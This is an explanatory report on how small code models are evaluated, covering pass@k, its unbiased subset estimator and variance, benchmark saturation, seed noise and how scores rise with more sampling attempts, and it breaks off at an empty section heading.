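# Pass@k and sampling temperature in evaluating small code models

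## How a code model is tested

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Researchers test one by giving it a fixed set of programming problems, running the programs it writes, and reporting the percentage that work. That percentage can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets at each problem (the k in a score called pass@k) and how much randomness is used in writing each attempt (a setting called the sampling temperature).

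### One token at a time

A language model builds a program out of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. The model uses the prompt and the text generated so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 262,000 tokens in Google's Gemma 4 models, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until a stop signal appears. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, OpenAI's early code model, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They ended an attempt as soon as the model began a new function, class, comment, if-statement or print-statement at the left margin, because it would otherwise have kept adding code that the problem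 did not require.

The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(program | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Small risks of error at each token compound over a whole program. As a rough example, suppose a program has 100 tokens and each sampled token has a 99% chance of staying on a path to a working program. Then about 37% of the finished programs work (0.99 to the power of 100). In real programs the risk is less evenly spread, since a few tokens, such as those that set which way a comparison points or whether counting starts at 0 or 1, probably account for most of it.

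The same prompt can produce a correct program once and a wrong one the next time. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B twice on 175 contest problems with identical prompts. The two runs produced the same text for only 44 problems, and one run solved 69 problems while the other solved 73. An attempt, or sample, is one complete program generated for one problem. Because a single attempt gives an unreliable estimate, Hasan, Waseem and colleagues (2025) drew ten for every problem in *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation*.

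### Running the program

Before 2021, researchers mostly scored generated code by comparing it with a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short word sequences two texts share. BLEU suits code badly, as one of the problems written by Chen and colleagues shows. It asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. A reference solution can go through the positions one by one and keep an element if its position leaves remainder 0 on division by 2 and its value leaves remainder 1. Changing that 0 to a 1 makes the program wrong, though only one character differs. Another programmer might use a slice to take every second element instead of checking each position. That program returns the same results but shares little text with the reference.

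Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for programs written by Codex-12B, their largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. For four randomly chosen problems, they plotted the scores of right and wrong programs separately. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. A rise in BLEU therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more programs work.

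Chen and colleagues instead used functional correctness, which other researchers had already applied to code translation. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. One reason they gave for this choice was that human developers judge code the same way.

The evaluator sends the model a problem description, often with a few worked examples, and keeps the remaining tests hidden. A script then runs the returned program in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, because nobody knows in advance what the program will do. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) allowed each program 6 seconds per test and 4 GB of memory, with no network access. A crash or a timeout on any test counts as a failure. There is normally no partial credit, so a program that passes nine tests out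 of ten scores the same as one that passes none.

The unit tests are the verifier, meaning they decide whether a program counts as correct. They measure something slightly different from programming skill. Ivanova and colleagues point out that a model with a sound algorithm can still fail because it misread the input format or printed its answer in the wrong layout. A wrong program can also pass if there are only a few tests.

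### The problem sets, and what is left of them

Four collections of problems, or benchmarks, supply most of the evidence on attempts and temperature.

- HumanEval came out with Codex in 2021. It has 164 Python problems, each with a function signature, a description and 7.7 tests on average. Its makers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had learned from public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to problems from many other sources.
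- MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, is a set of 974 short Python tasks that Google published the same year. Many studies use only part of it: *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), for instance, uses a cleaned-up subset of 257.
- CodeContests, from 2022, collects algorithmic problems from programming competitions, together with the official judges' test data.
- LiveCodeBench takes problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared, so that an evaluator can keep only those newer than a model's training data. Its latest release, v6, holds 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025.

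HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are later versions of the two older sets with many more tests per problem.

The strongest models of 2026 have little left to gain on most of these benchmarks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, puts frontier models at 95% or more on both HumanEval and MBPP. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) reports a similar 97.4% for its best single model on a Python version of HumanEval, but only 86.2% for the best model on MBPP. Vague problem statements may account for some of that gap. When Liang and colleagues added a few correct input-output examples to the bare descriptions of MBPP+, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 70.9% to 79.5%, and the other four models they tested also improved. A model cannot reliably return a list in the expected order if the description doesn't specify the order. Models may therefore have little left to gain on MBPP even at scores well below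 100%.

LiveCodeBench took longer to saturate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, lists scores of 88.8% to 93.5% for four frontier models. *BenchEvolver* (2026), a project that builds harder problems from saturated ones, classed 57 of 80 hard problems in LiveCodeBench v6 as saturated for frontier models. The evidence for CodeContests is thinner. Ivanova and colleagues include it among the static collections they call largely saturated, but they give no score. Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of 628 studies, concludes that HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench v6 now serve only as "legacy anchors", useful for comparison with earlier work.

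That verdict applies to fully trained large models. Even a very large model can score much lower before the final stages of training, which teach it to follow instructions and to reason. The base models in *DeepSeek-V4*, which have not had those stages, score between 62.8% and 76.8% on HumanEval. Small models also still have plenty of room to improve on the benchmark.

### What counts as small

The size of a model is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. There is no agreed limit for a small model. Hasan and colleagues set the limit at 10 billion parameters and compare 20 code models below it, from PolyCoder with 0.4 billion to Yi-Coder with 9 billion. *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering* (2026; SLM stands for small language model) classes models with 1 to 3 billion parameters as "tiny", 7 to 16 billion as "small" and 20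 to 34 billion as "medium". The 10 billion limit fits most of the research on attempts and temperature, so this report defines a small code model as one that writes code and has up to about 10 billion parameters.

All 20 models in that comparison date from 2022 to 2024. Researchers still use several of them, including Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (the number before the B gives the billions of parameters). Current small models are often general-purpose ones that also write code, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. Parameter counts for these models need care, since Gemma 4 E4B has 8 billion parameters in total, but Google counts only 4.5 billion "effective" ones, leaving out a large block of stored token data.

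People accept lower scores mainly because small models run on hardware they already own. Gemma 4 E4B takes 9 GB of memory at full precision and 2.3 GB in a compressed version for phones, while the family's 31-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB uncompressed. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, offers Qwen3.5-9B as a 19.3 GB download under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Code can stay on the user's machine, and there is no fee per request. Hasan and colleagues found that a 10% gain in performance can require nearly four times the graphics memory. They ran each test on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and one of the cards they used was a consumer model.

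Researchers use small open-weight models because they can set every detail of how the model picks its tokens and run thousands of attempts on a modest budget. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tests only four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters so that differences in size do not affect the comparison. Their scores still range from 34.1% to 78.0% on HumanEval+ and from 46.0% to 71.2% on MBPP+.

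The older benchmarks, then, still separate small models, though not equally well. Liang and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models on all three kinds of problem. These are their pass rates in percent when the prompt contained only the description:

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench (175 problems new in v6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.8 | 60.4 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82.8 | 66.3 | 23.4 |
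| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.8 | 66.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.5 | 72.2 | 56.4 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B score about the same on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, but Qwen3.5-9B leads by 16 points on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench is therefore probably the first of the three benchmarks to check when comparing current small models.

However, v6 stops in April 2025, so a model trained later may have seen its problems and their solutions, a weakness that grows with time. Ivanova and colleagues plotted monthly scores for ten strong models and found step-like drops at the dates when the models' training data ended. A high score on the older problems can therefore reflect memory as well as skill, for small and large models alike.

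Scores also depend on how the test is run. Qwen's model card gives Qwen3.5-9B a score of 65.6 on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 39.4 in the table. Liang and colleagues used only the newest problems and switched off the model's thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before the program, so the two scores need not contradict each other.

### The success probability

Every such score depends on the success probability p of each problem, which is the chance that one attempt passes the problem's tests, given a fixed model, prompt and decoding setting (the rules for picking tokens from the model's probabilities). In terms of the product above, p is the sum of P(program | prompt) over all the programs that would pass. Changing the model, the wording of the prompt or the decoding setting can change p.

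Chen and colleagues illustrate the range with three HumanEval problems and the success probabilities of Codex-12B on each:

- add 1 to every number in a list: p = 0.9
- sum the odd numbers at even positions in a list: p = 0.17
- undo a given function that scrambles a string by rotating its characters in groups of three: p = 0.005

The model solves the list problem nine times in ten, the sum problem about once in six, and the string-unscrambling problem once in 200. These rates are estimates, because nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible programs. Chen and colleagues drew 200 attempts per problem, so the string problem's rate of 0.005 may well come from a single correct program.

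A benchmark score averages such values into a single number. The average for these three problems is 0.36, which is not close to the value for any of them. A test with one attempt at each problem would not return 0.36 either. The model would solve exactly one problem about 76% of the time, two about 16% of the time, none about 8% of the time, and all three less than once in a thousand tests. Over 164 problems, much of this random variation cancels out, but the spread between easy and nearly hopeless problems remains.

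Because of that spread, the score depends heavily on the number of attempts. Codex-12B solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts, where a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed. The lower score matters to someone who plans to use the first answer, but someone with good tests and a computer that can run overnight may get closer to 70.2%. Small models need little enough compute to make overnight runs realistic, and their published scores come from many different settings, so it is unclear which score should represent such a model.

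## What pass@k means and how it is estimated

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem passes its tests. If one attempt passes with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So for one problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At k = 1 this is just p. A benchmark's score, which some papers call coverage, is the average of these values over all the problems. Here are the three HumanEval problems described earlier, with Codex-12B's success probabilities:

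| Problem | pass@1 (= p) | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum the odd numbers at even positions | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Unscramble the string | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. Putting the average success probability of 0.36 into the formula would give 0.99 for ten attempts instead of 0.63. Ten attempts would almost always solve a problem with p = 0.36, but none of these three problems has that success probability. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) give the same warning about pooled pass rates in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

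### From a search budget to 200 attempts

Chen and colleagues credit the metric to Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), and say that team generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. The 2019 paper, *SPoC*, describes a slightly different method, in which a system translated pseudocode into C++ line by line. A model proposed 100 candidates for each line, and a search tried combinations in order of decreasing probability, compiling each program and running it on a few public tests. Kulal and colleagues reported the "success rate at B", the share of test examples for which the system produced an accepted program within B trials. The rate was about 25% for the top-ranked translation alone and 44.7% with 100 trials.

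Those trials were not independent, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k does not describe them. The search followed a set order, and neighbouring programs often differed in a single line, so one misreading could make a long run of them wrong. In one example, the pseudocode tested whether a string "is half", meaning that it equals the word "half". The model gave more weight to an arithmetic reading, and the search used 1,511 trials on the wrong candidates. The search also stopped at the first program that passed the public tests, and the example counted as a failure if that program failed the hidden tests. Pass@k is less strict, since any passing attempt is enough.

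The direct way to measure pass@k is to draw exactly k attempts per problem and record a 1 if any passes and a 0 otherwise. This gives the right answer on average, but it is noisy. For a problem with p = 0.1, the true pass@5 is 0.41, but the direct method can only return 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.49. To reduce this noise, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and used these counts to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

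### Counting the subsets

If c of the n attempts passed, the estimate of pass@k is the probability that a random selection of k of the n attempts includes at least one that passed. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

1. There are C(n, k) possible picks.
2. A pick with no pass in it must come entirely from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such picks.
3. The share of picks with no pass is therefore C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).
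4. All other picks contain at least one pass, so the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

For example, a model might make n = 10 attempts at a problem, of which c = 1 passes. With k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 126 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.50. A pick of half the attempts has an even chance of including the one that passed. When only one attempt passes, the estimate is always k/n.

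If there are fewer than k failures, every set of k samples includes a pass, so the estimate is 1. At k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain pass rate, and at k = n it reduces to the direct method.

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value. The subset estimator is unbiased because any k of the n independent attempts are also k independent attempts, so each subset of k contains a pass with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The estimate is the fraction of these subsets that contain a pass, so its expected value is the same probability, even though the subsets overlap.

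Chen and colleagues also prove it with algebra. The number of passes is i with probability C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i), so the expected share of picks without a pass is

Σ [C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i), summed over i from 0 to n − k.

The three counting terms combine into C(n − k, i). Taking (1 − p)^k outside the sum leaves

(1 − p)^k × Σ C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−k−i).

The remaining sum adds the probabilities of every possible number of passes in n − k attempts, so it equals 1. The expected share of picks without a pass is therefore (1 − p)^k, the probability that k independent attempts all fail.

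The method needs n to be at least k, because it chooses k attempts from the n available. With fewer than k attempts, no unbiased estimate based only on c exists, because the expected value of any such estimate is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k. Any figure for pass@k with k greater than n is an extrapolation that depends on extra assumptions about the problems.

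Computing the formula as written is awkward, because the counts become enormous: C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58. Software can avoid them by multiplying small fractions instead. In the form that Milletarì and Kundu give, the share of picks without a pass is

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples from a model solves a problem. To estimate it, we generate n samples, where n is at least k, and count the c samples that are correct. The probability that k samples drawn without replacement from these n are all incorrect is (n − c)/n × (n − c − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1), and the pass@k estimate is one minus this product.

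Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt picked is a failure, given that all the earlier ones were. In the example, the product is 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6, which cancels to 5/10.

### The tempting shortcut

A simpler approach is to estimate p as c/n and substitute that into the definition, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. In the example above, this gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41, compared with 0.50 from the subset count.

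That single comparison doesn't show which method is better. If the true p happens to be 0.1, then the true pass@5 is 0.41 and the shortcut got it exactly right. The trouble appears over many repetitions, because ten attempts at a problem with p = 0.1 do not always produce one pass:

| Passes c out of 10 | Chance of this when p = 0.1 | Subset estimate of pass@5 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
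| 1 | 38.7% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 19.4% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 0.98 or more | 0.92 or more |

Weighted by their chances, the subset estimates average 0.41, the true value. The shortcut averages 0.35.

The shortcut underestimates pass@k on average because the function (1 − p)^k is convex, which means that the average of its values at two points is higher than its value at their midpoint. Suppose the true p is 0.1, and the estimate is 0 half the time and 0.2 half the time, so it is right on average. The estimated chance that all five attempts fail is then 1 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, or 0.66 on average, while the true chance is 0.59. Random error in the estimate of p therefore raises the estimated chance of total failure and lowers the estimate of pass@k. Chen and colleagues also explain that the shortcut amounts to picking k attempts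 from the pool of n with replacement, so the same failure can be picked twice.

More attempts reduce the bias. With 50 attempts instead of 10, the shortcut in this example averages about 0.40. But Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k. This makes comparisons between papers unfair, because a team that draws 100 attempts per problem will tend to report a higher shortcut score than one that draws 10 from the same model. The bias is worst for problems with p near 1/k, so the shortcut most underestimates the score of a model that solves most problems only occasionally.

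### Noise from the attempts

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one experiment. For one problem, Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance. Their argument takes two random picks of k attempts from the same n. The picks share some number r of attempts, and the overlap makes their results go together. Adding up over all possible overlaps gives

variance = Σ w(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], summed over r from 1 to k,

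where w(r) = C(k, r) C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) is the chance that the two picks share exactly r attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business tasks for AI agents, gives an equivalent formula. The true p is unknown in practice, so both papers put the observed pass rate in its place.

The standard error of the estimate depends mostly on how large n is compared with k. For p = 0.1 and k = 5, it is 0.49 with five attempts and the direct method, 0.33 with ten attempts, and about 0.07 with 200. For the string problem, with p = 0.005, the standard error of pass@100 at n = 200 is 0.32, almost the same as for pass@5 with ten attempts.

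Averaging over a whole benchmark helps a great deal. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) works out the worst case, in which every problem has whatever success probability makes the estimate noisiest. The paper is about diffusion language models, which need not write their tokens from left to right, but the calculation applies to any model. These are the largest possible 95% margins of error, in percentage points:

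| Benchmark | Problems | n = 32, k = 16 | n = 128, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | ±5.0 | ±3.4 |
| MBPP | 974 | ±2.0 | ±1.4 |

The paper concludes that two to four times k attempts are enough. Real margins are smaller than these because a typical model solves many problems nearly always or nearly never, and those problems add little noise. But the margin for a difference between two models is about 1.4 times as wide, or up to 7 points on HumanEval in the first column, which is too wide to rank two small models that are a few points apart.

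Pass@k can be noisier than pass@1 on hard problems. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, recommend pass@k as a low-variance way to follow a model's progress during training. Their approximate formula for its variance is k²(1 − p)^(2k−2) × p(1 − p)/n. On an easy problem, the power of 1 − p makes the variance almost zero, but on a hard one the factor k² dominates. With p = 0.01 and k = n = 16, the estimate of pass@16 has a standard deviation of 0.36, compared with 0.10 for the result of a single attempt.

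Wang and colleagues found that pass@16 tracked training somewhat better than pass@1. They drew 16 attempts per problem from successive versions of a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The rank correlation between HumanEval score and training progress was 0.58 for pass@16 and 0.51 for pass@1. One likely reason is that pass@16 rises more than pass@1 on hard problems as the model improves, which can outweigh its extra noise.

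### Noise from the problems

All of this concerns the score on one fixed set of problems. Someone who wants to know how well a model writes Python in general faces a second uncertainty, because another 164 problems would have given another score. Milletarì and Kundu combine the two for pass@1. If a benchmark has M problems, drawn at random from some larger pool, then

variance of the score = (variance of p between problems + average of p(1 − p)/n) / M.

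Making more attempts per problem reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from the choice of problems. For example, suppose 164 problems are drawn at random from a pool in which half have a probability p = 0.9 of being solved in a single attempt and half have p = 0.1. The 95% margin of error for pass@1 is ±7.7 percentage points with one attempt per problem, ±6.3 with ten, and ±6.1 with an unlimited number. The same holds for larger k, with each problem's pass@k in place of p.

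Treating every attempt as a separate piece of evidence can make the standard error of a pass rate too small. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu found a mean pass rate of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.073. Pooling the 400 results as if they came from 400 different tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct value.

A practical remedy is to resample whole problems. *One Success Isn't Reliability* computes its intervals for pass@1 this way. It draws problems at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, keeps all 20 results for each problem drawn, and recomputes the score. It does this many times, and the spread of the scores gives the interval. Resampling doesn't help if the benchmark's problems are unrepresentative, and HumanEval's were written by hand instead of sampled from real programming work.

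A comparison between two models is more precise when both attempt the same problems, since both then get the same mix of easy and hard ones. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen3.8-27B on 104 booking tasks before and after extra training. The pass rates were 0.534 before and 0.627 after, with standard errors of 0.033 and 0.035. The difference of 0.093 would have had a standard error of about 0.048 if the scores had come from separate sets of tasks, but its standard error was 0.011 when calculated from the differences on each task.

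### When every attempt fails

If none of the n attempts passes, the estimate of pass@k is 0 for every k up to n. The estimated standard error is also 0, because the formula uses the observed pass rate. This looks like certainty, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that it does not establish that p is zero. A problem with success probability p produces no pass in n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n, and this can be large:

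| Attempts, all failed | Highest p still plausible (95% limit) | Chance of this result if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | less than 0.01% |

If none of a problem's n samples pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on its per-sample pass rate is about 3/n. When k is half of n, the problem's true pass@k could still be as high as 0.78, whatever the size of n.

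Small models have more problems in this range, so the distinction between problems they rarely solve and problems they never solve matters more for them. For Codex-12B's string problem, with p = 0.005, 37% of experiments with 200 attempts would have no passes, giving a pass@100 estimate of 0. Another 37% would have exactly one pass and an estimate of 0.50, and the rest would have an estimate of 0.75 or more. None of these estimates equals the true value of 0.39.

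These errors don't bias the benchmark average, because the overestimates balance the zeros, but they can make conclusions about single problems wrong. Chen and colleagues used Codex-12B to screen extra training problems, drawing 100 attempts at each and discarding any problem with no passes as too ambiguous or too hard. A valid problem with p = 1% had a 37% chance of being discarded. Repeated failures can also come from the problem rather than the model, for example when the description omits something the tests require. Error bars based on observed pass rates will be too narrow for a weak model, because each problem with no passes adds no variance.

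### How much scores move in practice

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. Changing it changes which tokens the software draws, so running a benchmark with several seeds directly shows how much the score varies because of random sampling. Two studies from 2025 did this for small reasoning models, but on mathematics and science questions rather than code.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with 20 seeds each. Pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds. The variation was largest on two competition sets of 30 and 40 problems, where a single answer changes the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points, respectively. The paper reports these figures as standard deviations, but random variation between attempts cannot produce a standard deviation above about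 9 points on 30 problems, so the figures are probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

Several teams had reported gains from further training of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that on the 30-problem set, these gains fell entirely within the original model's range of scores across seeds. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how far averages over fewer attempts differed from the average over 64 attempts per question. With 32 attempts, the difference was generally about 1 point. The smallest model showed the largest differences. With a favorable seed, a small model could sometimes match or beat a larger one.

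Attempt noise should be smaller for code, mainly because the benchmarks have more problems. It falls with the square root of the number of problems, so a spread of 15 points on 30 problems corresponds to about 6 points on HumanEval's 164, if the mix of success probabilities is similar. Two identical runs by Liang and colleagues solved 69 and 73 of 175 contest problems, a difference of 2.3 points, which is consistent with this. A 2-point lead from a single run of HumanEval is therefore weak evidence that one small model is better than another.

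### What the formula takes for granted

The estimator assumes that the n attempts are independent and have the same success probability. To keep that probability the same, every attempt must use the same model, prompt and decoding settings. If an evaluator pools 100 attempts at a low temperature with 100 at a high one, the result does not estimate pass@k at either temperature. The hardware may also need to stay the same, since Hochlehnert and colleagues saw one 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 30-problem set vary by up to 8 points across five computer clusters.

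Attempts can be dependent without anyone noticing. Zhu and colleagues also ran each question up to 16 times with the same seed. In 37 of 48 such experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score did not change after the first attempt, which suggests that the later attempts were mostly copies. If all 16 attempts are copies of one program, the resulting pass@16 is really pass@1. Attempts are also dependent if the model is given the errors from an earlier try, as usually happens within a single run of a coding agent, so the whole run counts as one attempt.

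A cruder mistake is to count the wrong thing. In August 2026, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, described evaluations that set n to the number of test cases and c to the number of tests that one program passes. They give two examples, each with a single program that passes 40% of its tests:

- With 10 tests and 4 passes, the formula gives a pass@5 of 1 − 6/252 = 0.976.
- With 5 tests and 2 passes, it gives 1.000.

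Both programs are wrong, so each counts as one attempt and no passes. A program's tests are not independent attempts, because they all run the same code and a single bug can make many of them fail. With tests counted as attempts, the formula gives the probability that five tests picked at random include at least one that the program passes, which is not what pass@k measures.

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on simulated results for three agents and ten tasks. The faulty version gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while using the eight complete attempts per task as n gave scores of 0.00 to 0.13. They call the corrected score "reliability@k", but it is ordinary pass@k, not pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts pass. They say that current benchmarks make this mistake, but they examine only their own implementation, so it is unclear how common the error is elsewhere. The error is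 easy to spot because pass@5 cannot be estimated from one program per problem.

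## Why the score rises with more attempts

Two models can solve the same share of a benchmark with one attempt per problem and very different shares with ten. Suppose one model always solves the same 20% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 20%. Another model has a 20% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is also 20%, but all ten attempts at a problem fail with probability 0.8^10, or 11%, so its pass@10 is 89%.

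How much extra attempts raise the score depends on how p, the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, varies across the problems. Pass@1 is the average of p, so it doesn't show this variation. A model with a pass@1 of 20% can have a pass@10 anywhere from 20%, if it always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, to 89%, if p is 20% for every problem.

The gain from one more attempt is

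pass@(k+1) − pass@k = average of p(1 − p)^k,

because the extra attempt only matters if the previous k attempts failed and the new one passes. The score therefore never falls as k grows, and each attempt adds no more than the one before. The term p(1 − p)^k is largest when p = 1/(k+1). So the tenth attempt helps most on problems with p around 10%, and the thousandth helps most on problems with p around 0.1%. Each stretch of the curve depends on a different band of difficulty.

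### Codex, from 12 million to 12 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues measured this rise on HumanEval for eight sizes of Codex. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated pass@10 that each model would have if its p were the same on every problem.

| Codex size | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@10 with equal p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12M | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% | 18% |
| 25M | 3.2% | 7.1% | 12.9% | 28% |
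| 42M | 5.1% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 41% |
| 85M | 8.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% | 58% |
| 300M | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% | 76% |
| 679M | 16.2% | 25.7% | 41.0% | 83% |
| 2.5B | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% | 91% |
| 12B | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% | 97% |

(The paper's abstract has 70.2% for the largest model with 100 attempts, the figure quoted earlier.)

Every model scores far below the last column. The smallest one, with an average p of 2%, would reach 18% in ten attempts if it had the same chance on every problem, but it reached 3.6%. Its successes must come mostly from a few problems that it solves fairly often. Chen and colleagues tuned the temperature to the number of attempts (for the 679M model, 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100), so each row probably mixes temperatures, but that wouldn't explain such large gaps.

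The order of two models can also change as the number of attempts grows. A code-completion model from the company Tabnine scored 2.6% with one attempt, 4.4% with ten and 7.6% with 100. It was ahead of Codex-12M with one and ten attempts but behind it with 100. A difference of one point on 164 problems could easily be chance. Still, a real reversal is possible whenever two models' success probabilities are distributed differently across the problems, so a ranking by pass@1 need not hold at pass@100.

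### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 attempts per problem. On CodeContests, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. An average p of 0.02% means an average of two passing programs per 10,000 attempts, but about 93% of the problems had none and a few had many. If every problem had the same p, the model would have solved 86% of them.

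The eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved nothing on the same benchmark in 10,000 attempts per problem. With at least 100 problems, each model failed at least a million times, which puts its average p below roughly three in a million. The largest Pythia model has six times as many parameters as Gemma-2B, so size alone can't explain the difference. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained less code.

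That doesn't prove that p is zero. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem eventually, because a correct program is one of the possible texts. The practical question is whether it does so within a practical number of attempts. But decoding settings can make p exactly zero. Top-p sampling discards the least probable tokens at each step, and if every correct program needs one of those tokens, no number of attempts will solve the problem.

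Larger models also solve more problems when given more attempts, even on more realistic work. SWE-bench Lite is a set of real bug reports and requests from GitHub, each with its project's own tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, running inside a tool for editing code repositories, resolved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250.

Brown and colleagues also compared models within one family. The curves looked like the same S shape shifted sideways when k was plotted on a logarithmic axis. This shift means that the weaker model needs a fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach any given score. The pattern is only rough, because they judged it by laying the curves over each other. It can't hold for a model such as Pythia, whose score stays at zero.

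### Large ratios and small gains

Gemma-2B's score rose by a factor of more than 300 and Codex-12B's score on HumanEval by a factor of 2.5, but Codex-12B gained more percentage points. Chen and colleagues also ran Codex-12B on APPS, which has 5,000 test problems at three levels of difficulty.

| Model and problems | Attempts | Score | Ratio | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-12M, HumanEval | 1 to 100 | 2.0% to 8.6% | 4.3 | 6.6 |
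| Codex-12B, HumanEval | 1 to 100 | 28.8% to 72.3% | 2.5 | 43.5 |
| Codex-12B, APPS introductory | 1 to 1,000 | 4.1% to 25.0% | 6 | 20.9 |
| Codex-12B, APPS interview | 1 to 1,000 | 0.14% to 3.7% | 26 | 3.6 |
| Codex-12B, APPS competition | 1 to 1,000 | 0.02% to 3.2% | about 160 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 1 to 10,000 | 0.02% to 7.1% | over 300 | 7.1 |

The ratio of pass@k to pass@1 can't exceed k, and because no score goes above 100%, it also can't exceed 1 divided by pass@1. A model that starts at 28.8% can improve by a factor of 3.5 at most, while one that starts at 0.02% can improve by a factor of up to 5,000 if k is large enough. A very large ratio therefore mainly reflects a very low starting point, and the gain in percentage points is more useful to someone who needs working programs. CodeContests is also a small set in these experiments, with between 100 and 200 problems, so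 Gemma-2B's 7.1% is only about 7 to 14 problems.

Some of the remaining failures on APPS were programs that ran too slowly. Chen and colleagues gave each program three seconds. When they also counted programs that gave no wrong answers but ran out of time on some tests, the score with 1,000 attempts rose from 3.7% to 7.9% on interview problems and from 3.2% to 5.9% on competition problems. More attempts help with these failures only if the model sometimes writes a faster algorithm.

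### From exponentials to a power law

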